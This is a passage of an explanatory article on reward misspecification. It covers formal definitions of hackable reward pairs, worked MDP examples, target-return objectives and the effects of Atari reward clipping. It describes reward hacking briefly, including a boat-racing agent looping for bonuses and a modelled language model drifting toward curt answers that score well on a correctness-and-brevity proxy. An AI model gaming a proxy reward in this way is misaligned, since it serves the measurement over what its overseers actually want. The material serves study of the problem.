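# How the choice of reward function changes which policies are ranked best

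## Policies, returns and what it means for two rewards to disagree

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. The program may play a video game, steer a simulated car or write answers to questions. Someone has to supply the reward function, the rule that sets the number the program earns at each step. What people want is often hard to put into such a rule, so they use something easier to measure. The rule that would express what they want is the *true reward*, and the one they use is the *proxy reward*. The two can favour different behaviour. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a boat-racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items instead of following the track.

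A reward function ranks every possible policy by its expected total reward. Two reward functions can look similar, as a smooth curve and a step at a threshold sometimes do, and still rank the same two policies in opposite orders. Saying exactly when this happens takes a little formalism, nearly all of it standard.

### The model, with a machine as example

A Markov decision process (MDP) models choice over time using a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The *environment* is everything in the MDP except the reward function. Skalse and colleagues assume that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable.

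A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. It is deterministic if it always picks the same action in a given state. Following a policy produces a run of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the *return* of that run is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Later rewards count for less, so with γ = ½, r₁ is weighted by a half and r₂ by a quarter. The value J of a policy is its expected return.

A simple example is a factory machine with two states, good and worn, and two actions, run and repair. Running a good machine makes three working items and leaves the machine worn. Running a worn machine makes two defective items and leaves it worn. Repairing the machine makes no items and leaves it good, whatever its state was before. The machine starts good, and the discount factor γ is ½. A manager who counts all items would use the item reward, which is 3 for running a good machine, 2 for running a worn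 one and 0 for repairing. The customer cares only about items that work, so the sound-item reward is 3, 0 and 0 for the same three cases.

There are four deterministic policies. *Run-only* runs the machine whatever its state. *Run-and-repair* runs it when good and repairs it when worn. *Repair-only* never runs it. The fourth policy repairs a good machine and would run a worn one, but the machine then never becomes worn, so this policy behaves exactly like repair-only.

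It helps to count visits before computing J. The *visit count* of a state and action is the discounted expected number of times the policy takes that action in that state. Run-only runs a good machine once, at the start, for a count of 1, and a worn machine at every later step, for a count of ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. Run-and-repair runs a good machine at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for a count of 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3, and repairs a worn one at the steps between, for a count of ½ + ⅛ + … = 2/3.

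| Policy | Good, run | Good, repair | Worn, run | Worn, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Run-and-repair | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Repair-only | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 2 because the discounted number of steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) for any policy. The row sums are therefore a check on the arithmetic.

The value of a policy is then the sum, over all states and actions, of reward times visit count:

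J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

where F(s, a) is the visit count of action a in state s under policy π. Written as lists of numbers, R and F have one entry for each state and action, and J is their dot product. Under the item reward, run-only is worth 3 · 1 + 2 · 1 = 5 and run-and-repair 3 · 4/3 = 4. Under the sound-item reward the values are 3 and 4. The order has flipped.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as splitting J into two steps. The step from policy to visit counts does not involve the reward, and the step from visit counts to value is linear. If a reward also depends on the next state, averaging it over the possible next states gives a reward of the form R(s, a), though they point out that the two versions match only for the transition probabilities used in the averaging.

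Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, averaging two reward functions averages the policy's values under them. The average of the item reward and the sound-item reward pays 3 for running a good machine and 1 for running a worn one, as if the factory sold defective items at half price. We can therefore calculate, without simulating either policy, that run-only is worth (5 + 3)/2 = 4 and run-and-repair is worth (4 + 4)/2 = 4 under this reward.

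The same does not hold for averaging policies. Suppose the manager flips a coin once at the start to choose between run-only and run-and-repair, then sticks to that choice. The expected item reward is 4.5. If the manager instead flips a new coin every time the machine is worn, the visit counts are 1.2 for running a good machine and 0.4 each for running and repairing a worn one, and the value is 3 · 1.2 + 2 · 0.4 = 4.4. J is also not linear in the transition probabilities. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this nonlinearity matters, because theorems about faulty rewards often fail when the model of the environment is faulty instead.

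### Reversals and hackable pairs

A *reversal* is a pair of policies that two reward functions rank in strictly opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues build their central definition on it. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are *hackable*, relative to a policy set and an environment, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there is no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*. A single reversal anywhere in the policy set makes them hackable, however small the difference in value or odd the policies. A tie never counts as a reversal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition canonical and particularly strict, and Skalse and colleagues themselves concede that it may be too strict.

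The reward functions below illustrate the related terms using the machine example. Each gives 3 for running a good machine and 0 for repairs, and they differ only in the reward for running a worn one. The spoilage reward subtracts 2 for every defective item, as if each one ruined some material.

| Reward function | Pay for running a worn machine | J, run-only | J, run-and-repair | J, repair-only |
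|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Half-price | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sound-item | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Spoilage | −4 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

Two rewards are *equivalent* on a policy set if they rank the policies the same way, including ties. Doubling every entry of the item reward produces an equivalent reward. A reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. A reward of 1 at every step is trivial, since every policy then has a value of exactly 2. Equivalent rewards are never hackable. A trivial reward is never hackable with any other reward, because it ranks no policy strictly above another and so leaves no ordering to reverse. These facts don't help much in finding a workable proxy.

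R₂ is a *simplification* of R₁ if it turns at least one strict preference of R₁ into a tie, keeps all of R₁'s ties and reverses no strict preference. For example, the half-price reward is a simplification of the item reward on the four deterministic policies. Run-only and run-and-repair are worth 5 and 4 under the item reward but tie at 4 under the half-price reward, and both stay above repair-only. Two rewards can be unhackable without either being a simplification of the other, since each may have ties where the other has strict preferences.

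Hackability is symmetric in the two rewards, as swapping the names of the two policies shows. The motivation is not symmetric, because it treats one reward as the proxy and the other as the true reward. A policy with low proxy reward and high true reward is usually harmless, because training on the proxy is unlikely to find it. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They also considered counting only changes of policy that raise the proxy, and found that this gives the same definition. Any reversal, taken in the right direction, is a change of policy that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. With items as the proxy and sound items as the true reward, that change is from run-and-repair to run-only.

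Unhackability is not transitive. The half-price reward is unhackable with both the item reward and the sound-item reward, because in each comparison the only change is that a strict preference becomes a tie. Yet the item and sound-item rewards are hackable with each other. Skalse and colleagues show the same thing with a constant reward, which is unhackable with every reward. If unhackability were transitive, every pair of rewards would therefore be unhackable. So even when each proxy in a chain is unhackable with the next, the first and last may be hackable with each other.

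Whether two rewards produce a reversal also depends on the policy set and the environment. The item and half-price rewards have no reversal among the four deterministic policies, but adding one randomised policy creates one. This policy is a variant of run-only that runs a good machine with probability 0.9 and repairs it otherwise. It is worth about 4.74 under the item reward and 3.79 under the half-price reward, while run-and-repair is worth 4 under both. Changing the environment can also remove a reversal. If repairs never worked, run-and-repair would be worth 3 under both the item and sound-item rewards, while run-only would be worth 5 and 3 respectively, so there would no longer be a reversal between those two rewards among the deterministic policies. Calling a reward function hackable is therefore not very informative without naming the other reward, the policies and the environment.

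*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), a workshop version by Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger, uses "gameable" and "ungameable" where their later version uses "hackable" and "unhackable", with the same definition. According to a footnote in the workshop version, some authors used "reward hacking" for a wider category that included both reward gaming and reward tampering, where a program corrupts the process that produces its reward signal. The later version treats tampering as a special case of reward hacking and calls the line between gaming and tampering somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering if the state records its effects. The conference paper still has "gameable" in the labels of a figure, and the conference's official record lists it under the workshop version's title.

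### Best policy, full ranking and what training finds

People discussing faulty rewards tend to conflate three questions: which policy is best, how all the policies rank, and which policy a learning algorithm produces.

Agreement on the best policy is a much weaker condition than agreement on the ranking. The sound-item and spoilage rewards both rank run-and-repair first, but they order run-only and repair-only differently. Run-only returns 3 and repair-only returns 0 under the sound-item reward, while under the spoilage reward they return −1 and 0. The pair is therefore hackable even though both rewards have the same best policy. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) treats "same optimal policies" and "same ordering of policies" as separate relations between rewards, and notes that the same ordering implies the same optimal policies. The machine example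 shows that the converse is false. This makes it harder to infer a reward from behaviour, since even perfect behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous.

When a learner falls short of the best policy, the order of the policies below it determines how bad the result is. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, argue that this order matters, using a textbook grid world with a goal square and a fire square. If the task is simply to reach the goal as fast as possible, that description doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that idles at the start, though most people would want to distinguish them.

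Skalse and colleagues cite convergence to suboptimal policies as a well-known problem, so they make no assumption about the path that training takes through the space of policies. They ask only whether some improvement on the proxy reward could lower the true return. Because this test ignores the path, a positive answer predicts little about what will happen in training. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", since the program may never come near the policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

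A reward can rank policies correctly and still be hard to learn from. Abel and colleagues distinguish two jobs that a reward does, defining the task and leaving a trail of "bread crumbs" that makes the task learnable. Developers often train a language model on the scores of a reward model, a second network that has learned to imitate human preferences. They judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs of outputs that it puts in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if the scores barely differ among the outputs the language model is likely to produce, however accurate the reward model is. The paper's lower bound on training time scales as the variance of the scores to the power −⅓, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound about tenfold. In a simplified setting, where each output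 has its own adjustable parameter, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. Accuracy also measures only the order of single outputs, and a policy is a mixture of outputs, so even a perfectly accurate reward model can rank two policies in the wrong order.

We can answer all three questions for one pair of rewards using a small model from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). A language model faces one prompt and can give a useless answer, a curt one or a careful one. The proxy gives an answer one point for being correct and one for being brief. In the paper's illustration, the curt answer is correct 10% of the time and always brief, while the careful answer is correct 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. The curt answer averages 1.10 points under the proxy and the careful one 1.01.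 If the true reward puts a weight of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity, the values become 0.19 and about 0.83. The two rewards rank these answers in opposite orders, so the pair is hackable. The reversal involves the proxy's best policy, which is the case Li and colleagues single out as multi-reward hacking.

Li and colleagues then modelled training with an idealised version, free of sampling noise, of a common method that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. The model started with 50% useless answers, 45% careful ones and 5% curt ones. At first the careful answers became more common, because they too scored higher than the useless ones, and the true reward rose. Then the curt answers took over and the true reward fell. Li and colleagues proved that in this model the curt answer eventually wins from any starting point. But a run that stopped early enough would have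 ended with a higher true reward than it started with, even though the two reward functions and the reversal between them were the same.

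## A corridor: smooth reward against threshold reward

Replacing a smooth reward with a threshold reward can reverse a ranking of policies, even though the threshold seems to keep the line between bad and good and lose only finer distinctions. Skalse and colleagues show this with an agent in a corridor. The agent can move left, move right or stay still, and its reward depends only on its position. The true reward is a Gaussian, or bell curve, and the proxy is a step that is higher to the right of a cut-off. Skalse and colleagues draw both curves without coordinates, so the numbers here are illustrative.

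Suppose the corridor has three squares, A at position −2.5, B at −1.5 and C at −0.5, with a wall at each end. The smooth reward at position x is exp(−x²/2). The threshold reward is 0 for x < −2 and 1 for x ≥ −2.

| Square | Position | Smooth reward | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.5 | 0.044 | 0 |
| B | −1.5 | 0.325 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 | 0.882 | 1 |

The agent starts at B. One policy is to stay there, and another is to go left or right with equal chance and then stay put. Under the smooth reward, leaving averages (0.044 + 0.882)/2 = 0.463 per step after the first, against 0.325 for staying. Under the threshold reward, leaving averages 0.5, against 1 for staying. Both policies collect the same reward at the first step, while the agent is still at B, so that step doesn't affect the order. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving is worth 4.49 and staying 3.25 under the smooth reward.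 Under the threshold reward, leaving is worth 5.5 and staying 10.

Yet the two rewards never rank two squares in opposite orders. The smooth reward ranks C above B above A, and the threshold reward differs only in ranking B and C equally. Checking the proxy square by square would therefore miss the reversal, which appears only when a policy mixes squares, because the sizes of the gaps then matter as well as the order. An agent that leaves B is equally likely to gain the gap between B and C or lose the gap between A and B. The possible gain and loss are 0.558 and 0.281 under the smooth reward, but 0 and 1 under the threshold reward.

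The ranking reverses for any chance of ending at C between about 0.335 and 1, not just at equal odds. Under the smooth reward, leaving is better whenever that chance exceeds 0.281/0.839, or about 0.335. Under the threshold reward, leaving is worse unless C is certain, in which case it ties.

Deterministic policies do not produce a reversal in this corridor. Starting from B, such a policy can do one of five things. In increasing order of smooth value, with the smooth value given first and the threshold value second, these are settling at A (0.72, 1), shuttling forever between A and B (1.92, 5.26), staying at B (3.25, 10), shuttling forever between B and C (5.89, 10) and settling at C (8.27, 10). On these policies the threshold reward is a simplification of the smooth one in the formal sense, but adding a policy that uses a single coin toss is enough to break this relation. Skalse and colleagues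 prove that, over all randomised policies, any two rewards that are neither equivalent nor trivial have a reversal somewhere.

### What keeps the order of averages

On these three squares, the threshold reward is 1 wherever the smooth reward is at least exp(−2), or about 0.135, and 0 elsewhere. It never decreases as the smooth reward increases, so it cannot reverse the order of two certain outcomes, though it can easily reverse the order of two averages.

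A concave function, whose slope keeps falling, shrinks differences between high values relative to differences between low ones, which makes gambles less attractive. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, compare a certain $900,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,000. The gamble has the higher average, $1,000,000, but most people would take the certain sum. If the benefit of money grew as its square root, the certain sum would give a benefit of about 949 and the gamble an average benefit of about 707. A convex function, whose slope keeps rising, makes gambles more attractive.

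The bell curve is convex to the left of −1 and concave between −1 and 1. Far out on the left, each square towards the centre adds more reward than the one before, so an equal chance of moving one square either way is better than staying. Near the peak the gains shrink. If the three squares move half a unit to the right, to −2, −1 and 0, their smooth rewards become 0.135, 0.607 and 1. The gamble now averages 0.568, slightly less than the 0.607 for staying. If the cut-off also moves, to −0.5, only the last square earns 1. The gamble then averages 0.5 and staying earns 0, so the ranking reverses again, but this time the proxy ranks the gamble too high. The threshold reward acts like a concave function when the middle square is above the cut-off and like a convex one when only the best square is.

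The transformations that always preserve the order of averages are very few. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard result about *lotteries*, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate it for reinforcement learning. It assumes four things about a person's preferences:

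- They cover every pair of lotteries, though the person may be indifferent.
- They contain no cycles.
- Mixing two lotteries in the same proportion with a third does not change their order.
- For any outcome between a better and a worse one, some odds of getting the better rather than the worse are exactly as good as having the middle outcome for sure.

Preferences meet these conditions exactly when they rank options by the expected value of some utility function u. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which replaces u with b·u + a, where b > 0.

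The break-even odds explain the uniqueness. Under the smooth reward, the odds for square B are about 0.335, so its value lies about 33.5% of the way from A's to C's. Any other function that ranks all lotteries over the three squares the same way must give the same odds, and so must put B at the same fraction. Only the zero point and the unit are free, so setting the values of A and C also fixes the value of B. The threshold reward puts B 100% of the way up, giving it the same value as C. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, conclude that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it helps to express.

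Capping the rewards in a video game is usually a non-affine change of this sort. So is grading a language model's answers only as right or wrong when some wrong answers are worse than others. Whether such a change reverses a ranking depends on which lotteries are available in the environment. If a wall closed off square A, the original threshold reward would be 1 everywhere the agent could go, so it would be trivial and could not reverse any ranking.

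### A reversal without chance

Discounting also averages rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the weights on successive rewards add up to 10, so dividing each weight by 10 gives numbers that add up to 1, like probabilities. The value of a completely predictable run of rewards is therefore 10 times the expected reward from a lottery over the same rewards with those probabilities.

Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 0.5 at every step forever and a reward of 0 for three steps followed by 1 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first option returns 0.5 · 10 = 5 and the second returns 0.9³ · 10 = 7.29, so waiting is better. A threshold reward that counts anything of at least 0.5 as 1 raises the first return to 10 and leaves the second at 7.29, so waiting becomes worse. Neither option involves chance, but in terms of the lottery comparison, waiting is like a 27.1% chance of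 0 and a 72.9% chance of 1.

Whether the ranking reverses depends on the delay and the discount factor. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worthwhile under the smooth reward for up to six steps, since 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, above the immediate 0.5, and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Under the threshold reward, no delay is worthwhile. With the delay fixed at three steps, the ranking reverses only if the discount factor is above about 0.79, the cube root of a half. Below that, taking the immediate 0.5 ranks best under both rewards. At 0.99, the policy chosen by the threshold reward has a smooth return of 50 instead of about 97. Rankings among deterministic policies can therefore reverse too. They did not in the three-square corridor because the agent never had to cross a poor stretch to reach a better square.

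### A target for the whole run

It is often natural to apply a threshold to the total. A traveller with a train to catch wants to reach the station on time and may not care how early. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, studies policies that maximise the chance that the return reaches a target. The main example is on-time arrival, and another is a game in which a player needs a minimum number of points to reach the next stage.

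A target for the return is quite different from a threshold on each step's reward. In the waiting example, the smooth return was 7.29 for waiting and 5 for the alternative. A target of 6 for the return therefore ranks waiting first, whereas the threshold on each step ranks it last. A target for the return can reverse the order of two runs only if chance affects their returns. When both runs are predictable, the one with the higher return reaches every target that the other reaches.

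In this example, again with made-up numbers and no discounting, a coin toss sends an agent through a square with a reward of 2 or a square with a reward of 0. Both squares lead to the same junction, where the agent can take a certain reward of 1 or a gamble that gives 3 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. Its target is a total reward of at least 3.

| Policy at the junction | Expected return | Chance of at least 3 |
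|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 1 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Always gamble | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Gamble only after receiving 0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |

Constant gambling has a higher expected return than constant caution but a lower chance of reaching the target. The best policy for reaching the target has to depend on the result of the coin toss. After a 2, the sure 1 is enough to reach the target, so gambling can only reduce the chance of success. After a 0, the sure 1 is not enough, so the policy has to gamble. A policy that depends only on the current square must behave the same way at the junction after either result, so its chance of reaching the target is at most 0.5.

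A threshold can also apply to a policy's expected return. Requiring an expected return of at least 2 would accept all three policies in the table and rank them equal. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) separates these cases by where the threshold function appears in the formula. A target on each run puts the function inside the expectation, so its average is the probability of success. A target on the expected return puts it outside, where it applies only to the average return.

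### Can an ordinary reward express a target?

A *Markov reward* depends only on the latest step (the state, the action and perhaps the next state). Such a reward, defined on the same states, cannot always rank policies as the target does, even when nothing is random. For example, suppose an agent passes two coins, one after the other, and can take or leave each. Its state records only its position, and its target is to collect at least one coin. Taking the first, taking the second and taking both should all rank equal, above taking neither. Let a be the extra value that a Markov reward gives for taking the first coin, and b the extra value for taking the second. The three-way tie requires a = b = a + b, so both must be 0. But then taking neither coin ranks equal with the rest, when it should rank below them.

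Skalse and Abate prove a broader result about transformations of the return. If two Markov rewards share a discount factor of at least 0.5 and their returns put all conceivable runs in the same order, then one return is a positive affine transformation of the other. The theorem rules out the standard ways of modelling aversion to risk, such as taking the logarithm of the return, because those keep the order of runs but are not affine. They say it is unclear whether the limit of 0.5 is necessary, but some lower limit is. With a discount factor of 0.2, rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 for three states order all runs by the first step at which they differ. Rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 give the same order, but no affine transformation links the returns.

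This theorem assumes that the two returns have the same ties, so it does not cover a target, which creates ties. The coin example covers that case for one environment. The theorem also concerns every sequence of states and actions, including ones that a particular environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent's state reveals its whole path, a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. If the path split after the first coin, with different squares for agents that had taken it and agents that had not, a designer could give a reward of 1 at the end of every successful branch. Skalse and Abate object that this takes detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in another one.

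Skalse and Abate show that no Markov reward can rank policies by how many of several expected returns reach their targets, if there is a target that some policies reach and others miss. With a single target, for example, the ranking has only two levels. But under a Markov reward, a gradual change in the action probabilities changes a policy's value gradually, so if two policies have different values, some randomised policy has a value in between. Subramani and colleagues show that even a score for each complete run can fail to express a threshold. Suppose the task is to make a particular run happen with probability at least 0.5, and any higher probability is no better. A score that favours that run ranks a probability of 0.9 above 0.5, even though both satisfy the task equally well.

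A target on the expected return violates the rule about mixing, one of the four rules of rational preference. If the target is 5, a lottery with an expected return of 6 ranks above one with 4, but after an equal mix with a third lottery worth 10 the averages are 8 and 7, so both meet the target and rank equally. A target on each run obeys all four rules, because its value is the expectation of a function that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It fails a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues add to characterise the preferences that a Markov reward can express. Under this condition, putting the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step and is never negative. In the junction example, an agent that has received nothing has a 0.4 chance of success with the gamble and none with the sure 1. With a payment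 of 2 in front, the gamble still has a 0.4 chance but the sure 1 is certain to succeed, so the difference changes sign, which multiplying by a non-negative factor cannot do.

### Putting the running total into the state

The solution is to include what the agent has earned so far in the state. Farhi does this by adding the return that the agent still needs. In the junction example, this is 1 after a reward of 2 and 3 after a reward of 0, so the junction becomes two states. If the agent then gets a reward of 1 for finishing with the needed return earned, its expected return equals its chance of success, and ordinary learning methods apply. With discounting, the agent must also divide the return it still needs by the discount factor at each step, because later rewards count for less.

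*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar running total, called *stock*, for a wide range of goals about the distribution of returns. Many of these goals have no optimal policy that depends only on the original state, but have one when stock is added to the state. The researchers trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and could make it finish with various chosen scores by changing its starting stock.

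Some goals need no such memory even though a Markov reward cannot express them. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) studied problems with a fixed number of steps and no discounting. They asked when dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step, can exactly optimise a function of the return without a running total. Among expected utilities, it can do so only for linear and exponential functions. Exponentials work because the exponential of a sum is a product, so what the agent has already earned multiplies the value of every option by the same amount and does not change their order. With a target, what the agent has already earned can change which option is best, as the junction shows.

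The running total is hard to track because it can take a great many values, possibly infinitely many with discounting. Even a fixed policy's chance of success is hard to calculate. Following only the first n steps leaves the runs that end up very close to the target undecided. The contribution of the later steps shrinks as n grows, but the share of undecided runs need not shrink to zero, because the return may equal the target exactly with positive probability. In *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem*, Bertrand, Ghorpade and colleagues (2026) solved this for finite Markov chains, which is what a finite MDP becomes once the policy is fixed. They showed how to compute the probability of an exact hit, and so how to approximate the chance of exceeding the target to any desired precision. The key step is a proof that, with probability 1, a run that hits the target exactly passes through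 only finitely many different values of the reward still needed to reach the target.

Choosing the policy is harder. When the goal is to hit a target exactly, Bertrand and colleagues can compute the best chance of success among policies with finite memory. But they give an example in which every finite-memory policy succeeds with probability 0 and a policy with infinite memory succeeds with probability 1. Computing the best chance over all policies remains an open problem. Solving it would also settle whether an algorithm can always decide if some infinite sequence of rewards from a given finite set of whole numbers has a discounted sum exactly equal to a given fraction.

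## Ms. Pac-Man: capping rewards at one

Researchers who train programs to play video games adopted a threshold very similar to the one in the made-up corridor example as standard practice. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained neural networks on seven games for the Atari 2600, a late-1970s console, using the same settings for every game. Their program, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns to predict the return of each possible action from the screen image. The natural reward at each step is the change in the game score, but during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They then tested the trained networks on the ordinary score. A later version of DQN limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1, which has the same effect because Atari scores are whole numbers. This is usually called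 reward clipping, or capping.

Rewards were capped because scores differ enormously between games. The highest possible score is 10 in Surround and 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). A network learns by changing its weights a little after each prediction, and the size of the change depends on the error and a fixed learning rate. A rate that works for errors of about 1 can cause destructively large changes when errors run into the thousands. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues worked out that doubling the returns doubles the changes to the network's last layer but quadruples the changes to the layers below. Changes to the lower layers depend on both the error and the last layer's weights, and both grow with the returns.

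Capping let Mnih and colleagues use one learning rate for every game. They warned that it could hurt performance, since the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. An agent trained this way learns to collect rewards often, however many points each is worth. Capping changes nothing in Pong, because every reward there is already 1, 0 or −1.

In Ms. Pac-Man it matters a great deal. The player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts too. Van Hasselt and colleagues put a pellet at 25 points and a ghost at 100 or more, up to 1,600. Suppose that one policy eats 20 pellets, while another spends part of the same time hunting and eats 10 pellets and 4 ghosts. With ghosts at 100 points and no discounting, the totals are:

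| Policy | Points | Capped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 pellets | 500 | 20 |
| 10 pellets and 4 ghosts | 650 | 14 |

The hunter gives up 2.5 pellets for each ghost. This raises its total in points, where a ghost is worth four pellets, but lowers its total under the cap, where a ghost is worth one. The two rewards therefore rank the policies differently whenever the hunter gives up more than one pellet and fewer than four per ghost. For a 1,600-point ghost, the range is one to 64 pellets. The cap acts as a threshold reward here, as in the corridor.

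### Removing the cap in 57 games

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to train on the real score while keeping learning stable. Their method, Pop-Art, leaves the rewards unchanged and rescales the numbers that the network learns to predict. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the target returns, and trains the network on (target − μ)/σ. Whenever μ and σ change, it also adjusts the last layer so that the predictions stay the same when converted back to points. For example, if μ is 100 and σ is 50, an output of 2 stands for 200 points. If μ then rises to 120 and σ to 80, Pop-Art changes the output to 1, which still stands for 200 points. Because Pop-Art does not change the reward function, the ranking of policies stays the same.

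They ran Double DQN, a refined version of DQN, on 57 Atari games in three forms: with capping, with neither capping nor normalisation, and with Pop-Art in place of capping. For the second form they published no scores, only the sizes of the gradients, which determine each change to the weights. Across 95% of the games, typical gradient sizes varied by more than six orders of magnitude in this form, compared with almost four with capping and less than two with Pop-Art. They concluded that without capping or Pop-Art no single learning rate could suit all the games. Capping only partly narrows the spread, because games also differ in how often they give rewards.

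They trained on 200 million frames per game and then measured the real score over 100 episodes of up to 30 minutes each. Pop-Art did at least as well as capping in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%, the median difference was only 0.4 points in Pop-Art's favour, and the mean difference was 34 points. Individual games changed far more than the median suggests:

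| Game | Human | Capped | Uncapped with Pop-Art |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Centipede | 12,017 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Bowling | 161 | 68 | 102 |
| Time Pilot | 5,229 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Star Gunner | 10,250 | 60,142 | 589 |
| Skiing | −4,337 | −9,022 | −13,585 |

In Ms. Pac-Man, the capped agent showed no preference for ghosts over pellets. The Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts, and its score was 83% higher.

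In Time Pilot, by contrast, capping rewards happened to produce the policy with the higher total score. The uncapped Pop-Art agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earns many points and opens the next level. The capped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, which was a safer strategy. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute the result to the discount factor of 0.99. The agent makes about 15 decisions a second, so a reward half a minute away counts for only about 1% of its value, while the test adds up the score over a whole episode. Even the uncapped agent was therefore training on a proxy for the total score.

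Some of the Pop-Art agent's losses look like failures to learn rather than good play under a different reward. In Star Gunner, Chopper Command and Wizard of Wor, it scored slightly less than random play.

The experiment also changed more than the reward. The capped agent had a cap on its prediction errors as well, and its scores came from an earlier paper. A cleaner comparison comes from Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, who trained a single network to play all 57 games. They tried it with and without the cap, and with and without Pop-Art. The median scores, on the same human scale, were:

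| | Capped rewards | Uncapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Without Pop-Art | 59.7% | 0.3% |
| With Pop-Art | 110.7% | 107.0% |

Removing the cap ruined performance without Pop-Art but did almost no harm when Pop-Art was used, so most of the cap's benefit in this setting came from keeping rewards small.

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019) trained a separate agent for each game. They found that capping had a significantly higher median score than Pop-Art, although Pop-Art did much better in several games, including Centipede. They suggest that collecting rewards often, whatever their size, is a good strategy in many Atari games. If so, capping does well partly because its ranking of policies in those games is close to the ranking by actual score, so its success there gives little reason to trust it elsewhere.

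### Games where the cap hides what matters

*Return-based Scaling* (Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2021) states that capping makes Bowling and Skiing impossible to solve because the agent cannot recognise large rewards. In Bowling, a roll worth nine points earns the same capped reward as a roll worth one, so an agent that can reliably hit any pins has no reason to aim for more. Without the cap, the Bowling score of Van Hasselt and colleagues' agent rose from 68 to 102, still well below the human tester's 161. Discounting may be part of the remaining problem. When Hessel and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on undiscounted returns, it did very badly overall but beat some of the leading agents of the time at Bowling.

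Skiing gives a large negative reward at every step. The cap turns each of these into −1, so the capped return depends only on how many steps the run takes. Yet the agent did worse when van Hasselt and colleagues removed the cap, and they offer no explanation. Schaul and colleagues found that a new network in their own agent predicts returns near zero, far above the real ones in Skiing, and that its average prediction could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they started the predictions at the average return instead, the agent passed human level in under 2 billion frames, compared with 78 billion for Agent57, an earlier leading agent. This obstacle may not explain van Hasselt and colleagues' result, because their agent used Pop-Art, which already subtracts a running mean.

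In Asterix, the raw score causes the trouble instead. The score counter has six digits and resets at 1,000,000, giving the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Under the raw reward, the ideal policy is to stop scoring just before the reset. Schaul and colleagues found that these rare, enormous penalties made an agent with Pop-Art collapse repeatedly. A cap would reduce the penalty to one point.

### Same ranking, failed learning

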